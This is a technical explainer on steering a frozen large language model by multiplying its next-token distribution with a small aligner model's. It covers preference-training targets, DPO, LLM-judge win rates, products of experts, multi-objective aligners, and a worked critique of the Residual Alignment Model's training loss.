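# Steering a large language model by multiplying its next-token probabilities with those of a smaller aligner model

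## Next-token probabilities and what alignment training changes

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers usually change its behaviour by training it further, which alters its weights, the numbers it learned from data. Another method takes less computation and leaves the large model, called the proposal model (M), unchanged. As M writes, software multiplies its probabilities for the next piece of text by those of a smaller, separately trained model, called the aligner (Q), and rescales the result. "Alignment" here means only getting a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Ordinary alignment training already involves an implicit multiplication, which helps explain the new method.

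### From scores to text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given a prompt x and any text generated so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In the simplest procedure that *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) describes, the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities and stops when it draws a special end token.

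Each step depends on everything before it, so the probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". If a model gives "Sunny" a probability of 0.6 as the first token of its reply, and then gives the end token a probability of 0.5, the one-word reply has probability 0.3. Researchers mostly work with the logarithms of these probabilities, which turn the product into a sum.

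What the model puts out at each step is a list of raw scores, one per token, the logits. The softmax function makes probabilities of them: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Only differences between logits matter, and a lead of one point makes a token about 2.7 times as probable. Temperature, t, is a number that divides all the logits before the softmax:

p(token) = exp(logit / t) / (sum of exp(logit / t) over the vocabulary)

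A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and one above 1 flattens it.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the incoherence in text sampled from the full distribution to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but have substantial combined probability. The paper proposed nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. An older alternative, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens regardless of how the probabilities are spread.

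Suppose the text so far is "The weather today is" and the vocabulary has only four tokens.

| Token | Logit | Probability at t = 1 | Probability at t = 0.5 | t = 1 with top-p of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 3 | 0.644 | 0.865 | 0.665 |
| cold | 2 | 0.237 | 0.117 | 0.245 |
| mild | 1 | 0.087 | 0.016 | 0.090 |
| purple | 0 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0 |

At t = 1 the two leading tokens add up to 0.881, just short of 0.9, so "mild" gets in and "purple" does not.

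### The target of preference training

A model trained only on general text is a poor assistant because it may answer a question by repeating it or adding more questions. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did this at OpenAI with demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.

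Preference optimisation relies on the fact that judging answers is easier than writing them. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a reward model is trained to give each answer y to prompt x a number, r(x, y), that fits their choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' rewards. This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and 73% when answer 1 leads by one point. Ouyang and colleagues fitted a reward model to rankings for 33,000 prompts, then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to push the language model towards high-reward answers. Their labellers preferred the resulting model, with 1.3 billion parameters (weights), to the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

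Reward alone is a bad target, though. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the highest expected reward goes to a model that puts all its probability on the single best-scoring response. That would hold even if the reward captured human taste perfectly. Developers therefore add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and they measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

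KL(P ‖ R) = sum over y of P(y) · log( P(y) / R(y) )

This is the log of the ratio of an output's probability under P to its probability under R, averaged over outputs drawn from P. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and swapping them can change its value. In the weather example, the divergence of the t = 0.5 column from the t = 1 column is 0.14, and the reverse is 0.21.

Training then seeks the distribution P with the highest expected reward minus β · KL(P ‖ M), where M is the model before preference training and β sets the price of drift. This problem has an exact solution, the standard target of preference training:

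P\*(y | x) = M(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the normaliser, the sum of the numerator over every possible response. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the short proof that P\* maximises the objective. Written in terms of P\*, the objective is β · log Z(x) − β · KL(P ‖ P\*). The first term does not depend on P, and the second is largest when P equals P\*.

A smaller β shifts more probability toward high-reward answers. Suppose M gives a curt answer probability 0.8 and a helpful one 0.2, with rewards of 0 and 1. The target then gives the helpful answer probability 0.40 at β = 1, 0.65 at β = 0.5, and 0.93 at β = 0.25. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual trade-off, in which the model barely changes if β is too large, but overfits the reward and loses coherence if β is too small. Finding a good value normally means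 training the model several times.

The target multiplies the base model's probability for a response by a factor that depends on how good the response is. Korbak and colleagues read this product as Bayes' rule, with the base model as prior and the reward as evidence. A response that is nearly impossible under the base model therefore stays nearly impossible unless its reward is enormous. The formula doesn't require both factors to be in one set of weights. Ordinary training puts them there because nobody can compute Z(x), a sum over all possible texts, so developers train a single model to approximate the result.

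Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( P\*(y | x) / M(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels, leaving a loss that can be computed directly from pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The rearrangement is also useful beyond DPO, because the log of the ratio of any tuned model's probabilities to those of its untuned version defines a reward.

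### How many tokens change

The formula concerns whole responses, but at the level of single tokens, alignment training changes little. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had an aligned model answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most probable token, and checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and its chat version, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. Across three pairs of models, only 5–7% of tokens ranked below the top three. These were mostly words that set the style or expressed caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot". The base and aligned models differed most near the start of a response.

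Disagreements also cluster where the base model is unsure. *Nudging* (2024) reports that the base model's top token has a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these include over 80% of the positions where alignment matters.

Newer models trained for reasoning show a similar pattern, though it depends on the training method. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared next-token distributions before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The distributions were practically unchanged at over 83% of positions under one training recipe and at over 98% under another. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed them at many more positions.

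I would not read these counts as "alignment is superficial", as some have.

These counts are weaker support than they seem for the view, which Lin and colleagues favour, that alignment is superficial. In both experiments the base model continues text that the tuned model has already written, and an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The" strongly influences what follows. Without that text, the base model would soon write something else. A few tokens can also determine whether the gains from training appear at all. When the Qwen team inserted a small share of the trained model's tokens into the base model's solutions, those gains gradually returned, and a similarly small number of base-model tokens in the trained model's solutions eliminated them. A small aligner therefore has no correction to make at most positions, but a mistake at one of the others can do a lot of damage.

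### Reading a win rate

Most results on this kind of steering are win rates judged by another language model. The common benchmark is AlpacaEval, described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer 805 instructions. For each pair of answers, the judge, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and 50% means parity with the baseline.

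A win rate therefore means little without its reference. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025), which introduced an aligner method called the Residual Alignment Model, includes two fine-tuned versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 among its comparison models. One scores 8.6% against GPT-4 Turbo on general instructions, while the other, fine-tuned for summarising, scores 70.1% against the summaries that came with the dataset.

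Longer answers also win more often with judges. When Dubois and colleagues asked the same model to be either concise or verbose, its win rate went from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their length-controlled version fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. It then sets the length term to zero to estimate the win rate for answers as long as the baseline's. This narrowed the same model's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction can still mislead when a model writes only long answers or only short ones, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) warns, because the regression then has no variation in length to learn from.

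Length is one of several problems with LLM judges. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises earlier findings that strong judges agree with people more than 80% of the time on general chat, but are swayed by the order of the answers and favour text they wrote themselves. In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two small OpenAI judges the same 29 comparisons 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority, and the two judges' majority verdicts agreed on 76% of the comparisons. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so these results are nearer to a worst case than a typical one, but papers on steering also tend to report close contests. Several of their tests use about 300 prompts. At that size, the random choice of prompts alone gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of almost three percentage points, so a lead of one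 or two points on a single test is weak evidence.

### Why leave the large model alone

The main reason to use a separate aligner is cost. Many groups can fine-tune a model of 7 billion parameters but not one of 70 billion, as Xu, Sehwag and colleagues note in *GenARM* (2024), and conventional training must be repeated for each new set of preferences. If the large model is frozen (its weights stay fixed), one copy can serve several purposes, each with its own small aligner.

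*Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* roughly estimates how much training computation an aligner saves. If running an 8-billion-parameter model over an example takes one unit of computation, the backward pass that works out the weight changes takes two. Fine-tuning the large model therefore takes three units per example, while training a 1-billion-parameter aligner on a pair of responses takes 0.75, a quarter as much. For DPO on the large model, the paper counts eight units and claims a 13.33-fold saving, but its own figures give about 10.7. The estimate leaves out the computation the large model needs to generate responses beforehand when the training data has no preference pairs. It also leaves out the computation needed to run a second model for every token once the system is in use, which ordinary fine-tuning does not require.

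People who want to change a model's behavior sometimes cannot train it, whatever their budget, because they have no access to its weights. They can still use a method that works on next-token probabilities, if the model's owner exposes those probabilities.

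## Multiplying two next-token distributions

Steering by multiplication needs only two lists of numbers at each step: the proposal model's next-token probabilities and the aligner's. Write s for the text so far, meaning the prompt plus the tokens of the reply up to this point. Both models read s, and the software gives each token v in the vocabulary the probability

P(v | s) = M(v | s) · Q(v | s)^w / Z(s)

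The normaliser Z(s) is the sum of the numerator over the vocabulary. The exponent w, called the guidance weight, sets how strongly the aligner influences P. The software draws the next token from P, and both models then take the longer text as input. This token-level product is normalised at every token, whereas a variant normalises only once, over whole responses.

Suppose someone has asked "Can you help me move house on Saturday?" and the reply can begin with only three tokens.

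| First token | M | Q | M · Q | Product (w = 1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.222 | 0.35 |
| Sure | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.667 | 0.45 |
| Maybe | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.111 | 0.20 |

The entries under M · Q add up to 0.27, and dividing each by 0.27 gives the product column. M makes "No" twice as probable as "Sure", and Q makes "Sure" six times as probable as "No", so "Sure" is three times as probable as "No" in the product.

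In practice, programs add logits. The totals in the two models' softmax functions are the same for every token, so they cancel when the software rescales the product. With m(v) and q(v) for the two models' logits,

P(v | s) = softmax( m(v) + w · q(v) )

Once both models have run, combining their probabilities takes one multiplication and one addition for each token in the vocabulary. The calculation makes sense only if each entry stands for the same piece of text in both models' probability lists.

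GenARM (Xu et al.) uses this rule with a language model trained on preferences as the aligner, and writes the exponent as 1/β. The notation comes from the factor exp(r/β) in the standard target of preference training, which becomes Q to the power 1/β if the reward r for a token is the log of the aligner's probability Q. A guidance weight of 2 therefore corresponds to β = 0.5, and a user can change the weight between prompts without any training.

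### Changing the guidance weight

| w | No | Sure | Maybe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.398 | 0.487 | 0.115 |
| 1 | 0.222 | 0.667 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.878 | 0.073 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.989 | 0.010 |

At w = 0, the aligner has no effect. "Sure" becomes more likely than "No" at about w = 0.39, and at large w the aligner's top token has nearly all the probability.

As w increases, the probability of "Maybe" first rises and then falls. A small increase in w raises a token's probability only if the aligner's log-probability for that token is above the average under the current P. At w = 0, "Maybe" is above that average because most of the probability is on "No", which has the lowest probability under the aligner. Once "Sure" dominates, "Maybe" is below the average. More guidance therefore doesn't steadily raise the probability of every token to which the aligner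 gives a higher probability than M does. A negative weight would push the text away from the second model, as proxy-tuning does with its untuned model.

### Vetoes and sharpening

An aligner that gives every token the same probability changes nothing, because the constant cancels. If M is uniform instead, P at w = 1 is simply Q. Otherwise, each model's influence depends on how confident it is. Suppose M had given "No" a probability of 0.98 and the other two tokens 0.01 each. With the same aligner, the product keeps "No" at 0.916, while an average would cut it to 0.54. This is useful because base and aligned models differ mainly where the base model is unsure, and where it is confident, a noisy aligner does little damage. But it also makes the base model's confident mistakes hard to correct. Here, "Sure" would overtake "No" only at a weight of about 2.6.

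If either model gives a token zero probability, its probability in the product is also zero. The softmax never produces an exact zero, but a very small probability has nearly the same effect. If the aligner's probabilities were (0.001, 0.666, 0.333), "No" would drop from 0.6 to 0.003 in the product, whereas an average would leave it at 0.30. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the probabilities that the small model GPT-2 gives after "My favorite physicist is" and after "My favorite author is". "James Baldwin" is a likely completion of the author prompt but gets a low probability in the product because it is unlikely after the physicist prompt.

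Either model can exclude a token by giving it zero probability. No finite weight can restore a token that M excludes, so the aligner can only reweight continuations that M could already produce. If no token has nonzero probability under both models, Z(s) is zero and the rule doesn't define a distribution.

If the aligner is identical to the proposal model M, the product is M squared and rescaled, which turns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into (0.783, 0.196, 0.022). M would give the same distribution at a temperature of 0.5. In general, a copy of M with weight w has the same effect as a temperature of 1/(1 + w).

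An aligner that resembles the large model M still changes its output by sharpening the distribution. Aligners often come from the same model family as M and favor many of the same tokens, so some of a measured improvement could come from sharpening alone. Running M by itself at a lower temperature would help check this. Multiplying has the opposite effect when the two models favor different tokens. For example, multiplying (0.9, 0.1) by (0.1, 0.9) and normalizing gives an even split, which is flatter than either.

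### Products of experts

The operation is much older than large language models. *Products of Experts* (Hinton, 1999) proposed combining several probabilistic models, called experts, by multiplying their probabilities and renormalising. The usual alternative was a mixture, a weighted average of the models' probabilities. Averaging makes distributions vaguer, which is a serious handicap when the data must satisfy many constraints at once. In a product, each expert can specialise in one constraint. For sentences, one expert could give high probability to any string whose tenses agree, and another to any string whose subject and verb agree in number. A string that breaks either rule gets a low probability from one expert, and therefore from the product.

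The journal version, *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002), explains the product distribution through sampling. Every expert draws a sample independently, and all of them redraw until their samples agree. The agreed samples follow the product distribution. In the example, M and Q would agree on a single try with probability 0.27, which is the normaliser at w = 1. This procedure is far too slow for large objects such as images or whole sentences, and the difficulty of sampling was the main drawback of the approach. A next-token distribution avoids the problem because a program can add up the products over the vocabulary.

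Hinton trained the experts together, so that each could make up for the others' errors. In steering, M is frozen before the aligner exists. This makes steering closer to what statisticians call a logarithmic opinion pool, which takes a weighted average of the log-probabilities of finished models. Hinton restates the result that, when the weights add up to one, the KL divergence from the true distribution to the pool is never larger than the weighted average of the divergences to its members. The difference is −log Z, where Z is the pool's normaliser.

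With weights of one half each, the pool in the example is (0.291, 0.504, 0.206) and its normaliser Z is 0.842. The gain is 0.17 whatever the truth is. If the two models are identical, Z is 1 and there is no gain. The guarantee is relative to the average member, so the better model may still be closer to the truth than the pool.

The exponents in the steering rule add up to 1 + w instead of one. For any positive w, the rule is equivalent to pooling the two models with weights 1/(1 + w) and w/(1 + w), then sharpening the result with a temperature of 1/(1 + w). At w = 1, each model has an exponent of 1 instead of one half, which is the same as sampling from the equally weighted pool at a temperature of 0.5. The same sharpening appeared when Q was a copy of M.

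### What the product and the average each minimise

Chan and colleagues place pools and averages in a single family, the generalised means. With a for the share given to M and a parameter τ,

P(v) = ( a · M(v)^τ + (1 − a) · Q(v)^τ )^(1/τ) / Z

At τ = 1 this is the ordinary average. As τ approaches 0 it becomes the pool, M^a · Q^(1−a), rescaled. As τ goes to minus infinity, it takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each token. The paper proves that each member of the family uniquely minimises a weighted sum of divergences to the models, with a different divergence for each τ. The theorem is about distributions over whole strings, but the same proof works for distributions over a vocabulary.

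The pool is the distribution P that minimises a · KL(P ‖ M) + (1 − a) · KL(P ‖ Q). The average minimises the same sum with the arguments swapped, a · KL(M ‖ P) + (1 − a) · KL(Q ‖ P), which is why the two behave differently. KL(P ‖ M) is large when P puts probability on a token that M almost never produces, so the pool gives little probability to any token that either model almost never produces. KL(M ‖ P) is large when P leaves out a token that M does produce, so the average keeps every token that either model produces.

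In the example with equal shares, the first sum is 0.171 for the pool, 0.180 for the average and 0.230 for the steering product. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to the steering rule. A short calculation shows what that rule minimises:

KL(P ‖ M) + w · KL(P ‖ Q) + w · H(P)

H(P) is the entropy of P, which increases as P spreads its probability more evenly. The last term favors concentrated distributions and causes the extra sharpening.

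### Accuracy of products and averages

The probability that an average of two models gives to the correct answers is the average of their accuracies, so it cannot exceed the accuracy of the better model. A product can exceed it. If "Sure" is the right reply, M gives it probability 0.3, Q gives it 0.6, their average gives it 0.45 and the product gives it 0.667. But if "No" is right, the product gives it only 0.222, less than the average does. When both models favor the same wrong token, the product gives the right one a lower probability than either model does.

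Chan and colleagues tested this with three instruction-tuned models on five tasks, with 100 problems per task. In the main comparison, the two "experts" were the same model given two different prompts. Both had equal weight, so the product here is the pool. They approximated the distribution over whole answers instead of rescaling at every token. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy for the better single prompt, the average and the product, in that order.

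| Task | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) | Phi-4 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1 / 37.5 / 41.2 | 13.6 / 9.6 / 15.8 | 26.2 / 27.3 / 28.5 |
| Database queries | 36.9 / 39.3 / 41.9 | 54.5 / 52.4 / 56.2 | 36.4 / 33.6 / 35.7 |
| JSON documents | 86.1 / 86.9 / 88.9 | 95.9 / 95.5 / 95.5 | 87.8 / 86.1 / 87.1 |
| School mathematics | 73.6 / 73.4 / 78.1 | 84.8 / 75.0 / 77.2 | 15.4 / 3.9 / 33.1 |
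| Multiple choice | 58.3 / 49.7 / 54.5 | 73.3 / 71.9 / 72.8 | 77.2 / 74.2 / 75.3 |

The product scores higher than the average in 14 of the 15 cases and ties in the other. It scores higher than the better single prompt in only 8 of the 15. The paper describes the gains over the best single model as consistent except on multiple-choice questions, but the product also falls short in four cases outside that task.

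Some of the averages in the table are higher than theory allows. On database queries with Llama, the average scored 39.3, but an exact average would have scored about 36.9. The method followed only ten partial answers at a time, so its scores are approximate. Chan and colleagues found that the average moved towards its theoretical value as they increased that number. With 100 problems per task, a lead of a point or two is weak evidence. Phi-4's very low mathematics scores are probably due more to the format of its answers than to its arithmetic, so the jump from 15.4 to 33.1 is hard to interpret.

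The product's advantage over averaging seems to come more from giving low probability to tokens that are unlikely under either distribution than from multiplication itself. Taking the smaller of the two probabilities, the strictest rule in the family, scored higher than the product in 11 of the 15 cases, mostly by small margins. Gains came mainly on problems where both prompts had moderate success. When one prompt was much better, combining the two scored lower than using the better prompt alone. On school mathematics, Qwen scored 84.8 with one prompt, 66.8 with the other, and 77.2 with the product.

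That last result is a reason for caution in steering, where the aligner is usually the less capable model. Chan and colleagues' two experts attempted the same task, though, while an aligner can learn a correction that M lacks and can be given a different weight from M. Their evidence supports multiplying distributions rather than averaging them, but it doesn't show whether a particular aligner will improve a particular large model.

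### Several aligners at once

The rule extends to any number of aligners, each with its own weight:

P(v | s) = M(v | s) · Q₁(v | s)^w₁ · Q₂(v | s)^w₂ · … / Z(s)

Adding a second aligner adds one more weighted term to the sum of logits. Suppose the second aligner, trained for caution, gives "No", "Sure" and "Maybe" the probabilities (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). With weights of 1 for both aligners, the result is (0.182, 0.545, 0.273), up from 0.111 for "Maybe" with the first aligner alone. With weights of 0.5 for both, the result is (0.367, 0.449, 0.184), and M has more influence.

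Xu and colleagues used this to trade off helpfulness against harmlessness. They used PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, a dataset with separate labels for which of two answers is more helpful and which is less harmful. They trained one aligner on each set of labels, both starting from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, and used the two together to steer the original Alpaca-7B. They varied the aligners' weights from 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness to 0 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness. GPT-4 compared the steered model's answers to 500 prompts with the unsteered model's, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

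The resulting trade-off was better than that of Rewarded Soups, which fine-tunes one model per objective and averages their weights. It was comparable to that of reinforcement learning on a combined reward, which needs a new training run for every balance. When asked how to post a tweet that looks as if it came from the president, a model trained only for helpfulness explained how, and one trained only for harmlessness refused. The guided model advised against impersonation and suggested a parody account. The same two aligners also steered a 65-billion-parameter Alpaca along both dimensions, although Xu and colleagues lacked the resources to train a model of that size for comparison.

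The weights in this experiment are hard to interpret because an aligner with larger differences between its logits has more influence at the same weight. The weight multiplies the logits, so doubling every logit has the same effect as doubling the weight. The two aligners came from training runs with different scaling settings, so a harmlessness weight of 5 does not mean five times the influence of a helpfulness weight of 1.

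Later work found that separately trained aligners follow the requested balance poorly. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, including Xu, 2025) repeated the experiment with 11 balances and with reward models as judges. It compared GenARM's two aligners with a single aligner that receives the desired balance as an input and learns both objectives together. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and added another single-aligner design, in which the balance rescales and shifts features shared by both objectives.

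Both papers use two scores, and higher is better on each. Coverage (hypervolume) measures how large an area of good trade-offs the method reaches. Match (mean inner product) multiplies each requested weight by the reward obtained for that objective and adds the results.

| Retest and method | Coverage, 7B | Match, 7B | Coverage, 65B | Match, 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PARM*: two aligners (GenARM) | 99.34 | 0.80 | 114.76 | 1.81 |
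| *PARM*: one joint aligner (PARM) | 113.38 | 2.59 | 121.73 | 3.46 |
| *UniARM*: two aligners (GenARM) | 97.68 | 1.78 | 111.72 | 1.99 |
| *UniARM*: one joint aligner (PARM) | 108.95 | 2.75 | 120.85 | 3.52 |
| *UniARM*: one joint aligner (UniARM) | 129.16 | 3.58 | 131.81 | 3.76 |

GenARM still covered more than Rewarded Soups, which scored 69.79 in the first retest, but its match score was lower than Rewarded Soups' 1.40. *PARM* attributes the mismatch to training the aligners without knowledge of each other. The weights may also be a cause, because the retests required them to add up to one, so the harmlessness aligner's weight never went above 1, whereas Xu and colleagues had gone up to 5. The match score is also an imperfect measure of control, because it rises whenever rewards rise overall. GenARM's match score rose from 0.80 to 1.78 between the two retests of the 7B model, so the ranking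 is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps.

Using a single aligner also takes less compute than using several, since every aligner in the product has to process every token. When Xie and colleagues steered a 13-billion-parameter model for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, generating 128 tokens took 18.6 seconds with three 7-billion-parameter aligners and 8.7 seconds with one.

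## What the aligner has to learn

If the steered model is to produce whole responses according to a target distribution T, the product of the large model's distribution M and the aligner's distribution Q must equal T after rescaling. This requires Q to be proportional to T/M. The aligner therefore has to learn how much to correct M's probability for each response, which is different from learning to write good responses.

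Take a prompt with only three possible responses, A, B and C.

| Response | M | T | T/M | Ideal Q | M · Q | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.072 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.667 | 0.40 | 0.120 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.048 | 0.2 |

The ratios add up to 4.167, and dividing each by that total gives Q. The aligner's most probable response is C, although T's is B, because M's probability for C is too low by the largest factor. If M already matched T, every ratio would be 1 and the ideal aligner would give all responses, even odd ones, the same probability, which no ordinary language model does.

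The aligner has to learn the correction that turns M into T. A small model trained to imitate T would be a poor aligner, because T already equals M times the correction, and multiplying T by M counts M twice. Even if the small model learned T perfectly, the product P would be (0.514, 0.429, 0.057). Its distance from the target, KL(T ‖ P), is 0.166, compared with 0.186 for M alone, so nearly all of the error remains.

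This assumes a guidance weight of 1. For another weight w, the ideal aligner is (T/M)^(1/w), rescaled to sum to 1. At w = 2 it is flatter, at (0.207, 0.378, 0.414), because squaring its probabilities when the models are combined will widen the relative differences between them.

### The importance weight

Statisticians call T/M the importance weight. In importance sampling, they estimate an average under T by drawing from M and multiplying each draw's contribution by its weight. In the example, a thousand typical draws from M contain 600 As, 300 Bs and 100 Cs. With weights of 0.5, 1.667 and 2, they count as 300, 500 and 200, which are T's proportions. The estimate becomes noisy when the weights are very uneven. If M gave C a probability of 0.001, C would have a weight of 200 but appear only about once in a thousand draws, so the estimate would depend on whether it appeared in the sample.

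*Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* bases the Residual Alignment Model on this reading. The model's target is the distribution of answers in a fine-tuning dataset, which the paper treats as a biased subset of the data M learned from. The paper assumes that M gives some probability to every answer in the dataset and that the two distributions are not too different. Under these assumptions, the importance weights for each prompt add up to a constant k (4.167 in the example), so T/(k · M) is a proper distribution that a language model can in principle represent. Nobody needs to know k, because it cancels when the software rescales the product.

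### Deriving the Residual Alignment Model's loss

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. The derivation starts from the loss of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, applied to the product P instead of to a single model. Write E_T[…] for an average over answers drawn from T, and E_M[…] for an average over responses drawn from M. The loss for one prompt is

L = −E_T[ log P(y | x) ]

Substituting P = M · Q / Z splits it into three terms:

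L = −E_T[ log M ] − E_T[ log Q ] + log Z, where Z = E_M[ Q ]

The term with log M doesn't depend on the aligner, so training can ignore it. The term −E_T[log Q] falls as Q gives more probability to the dataset's answers. The term log Z falls as Q gives less probability to the responses M already tends to produce. Their sum is smallest exactly when Q is proportional to T/M. (The paper also puts the average over prompts inside the logarithm, where strictly it belongs outside, but this does not affect the later steps.)

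Up to this point the method would hit its target. The trouble is log Z, the logarithm of an average over every response M could give. Hinton met the same obstacle with products of experts: maximising the likelihood of the data is difficult because even approximating the derivatives of the renormalisation term is hard. The Residual Alignment Model gets round it with Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms:

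log E_M[ Q ] ≥ E_M[ log Q ]

Putting the right-hand side in place of log Z gives a lower bound on the loss. The paper then introduces a constraint on E_M[log Q] with a Lagrange multiplier λ between 0 and 1, writes α for 1 − λ, and arrives at the loss it uses in training:

L_α = −E_T[ log Q ] + α · E_M[ log Q ]

Training makes Q fit the target answers better and M's own responses worse, with the second effect weighted by α. With a supervised dataset, M is needed only to generate one set of responses to the prompts before training. With preference data, M doesn't need to generate any responses, because the chosen answers serve as samples from T and the rejected answers stand in for samples from M.

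### The bound is on the wrong side

Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound on the loss here, so the loss can stay the same or rise even as the bound falls. Reducing the loss indirectly requires an upper bound, because lowering it eventually forces the loss down.

In the three-response example, the bound and the full loss can move in opposite directions. At the ideal aligner, (0.12, 0.40, 0.48), the full loss is 1.03 and the bound is 0.84. Changing the aligner to (0.01, 0.50, 0.49) lowers the bound to 0.04, which looks like a large improvement, but raises the full loss to 1.50. The product is then (0.029, 0.732, 0.239), so response A appears 3% of the time instead of the 30% it should. As the aligner's probability for A approaches zero, the bound goes to minus infinity and the full loss to plus infinity.

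The Residual Alignment Model's loss is a negative log-likelihood, so a lower bound on the loss is an upper bound on the log-likelihood. Minimising the bound on the loss raises that upper bound, which does not guarantee that the likelihood itself rises. The method may look harmless because variational inference also uses a lower bound, but there researchers raise a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Even then, Hinton and Teh (2001) note, the log-likelihood is not guaranteed to rise, because the quantity being increased is the log-likelihood minus a penalty for the inaccuracy of the approximation.

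The Lagrange step also has a sign inconsistency. The paper states its constraint as a ceiling, E_M[log Q] ≤ U, which in a minimisation would give that term a weight of 1 + λ. The paper's weight of 1 − λ corresponds to a floor, E_M[log Q] ≥ U, which stops the aligner from driving the probability of M's responses towards zero. A floor is the sensible constraint, since the bound on its own has no minimum. But the paper sets α by hand rather than solving for λ, so the final loss is best judged by what it trains the aligner to do.

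### The optimum of the final loss

Collecting the terms for each response, the final loss is the sum over y of −(T(y) − α · M(y)) · log Q(y). If T − αM is positive for every response, the minimum is at

Q(y | x) = ( T(y | x) − α · M(y | x) ) / (1 − α)

T − αM is a difference, but the correct answer is a ratio. If T − αM is negative for some response, the loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the aligner's probability for that response approaches zero.

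| Aligner | Q | Product | KL(T ‖ P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) | 0.186 |
| α = 0 | (0.300, 0.500, 0.200) | (0.514, 0.429, 0.057) | 0.166 |
| α = 0.1 | (0.267, 0.522, 0.211) | (0.474, 0.464, 0.062) | 0.133 |
| α = 0.3 | (0.171, 0.586, 0.243) | (0.340, 0.580, 0.080) | 0.071 |
| α = 0.5 | (0, 0.700, 0.300) | (0, 0.875, 0.125) | infinite |
| T/M, rescaled | (0.120, 0.400, 0.480) | (0.300, 0.500, 0.200) | 0 |

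At α = 0, the loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and the aligner learns to copy T. Raising α moves the product closer to T at first, but no value of α makes them match. Response C stays too rare because subtracting a share of M never makes C more probable than B in the aligner. Above α = 0.5, the coefficient for A becomes negative and the loss has no minimum.

The limit on α is the smallest value of T/M across all responses, which is 0.5 in the example. With real text it is practically zero, because M will sometimes produce an answer that nobody would put in a fine-tuning dataset. A finite training set makes this worse, because a response sampled from M will almost never appear word for word among the target answers, so only the negative term applies to it. So for any α above zero, the loss on real data has no minimum.

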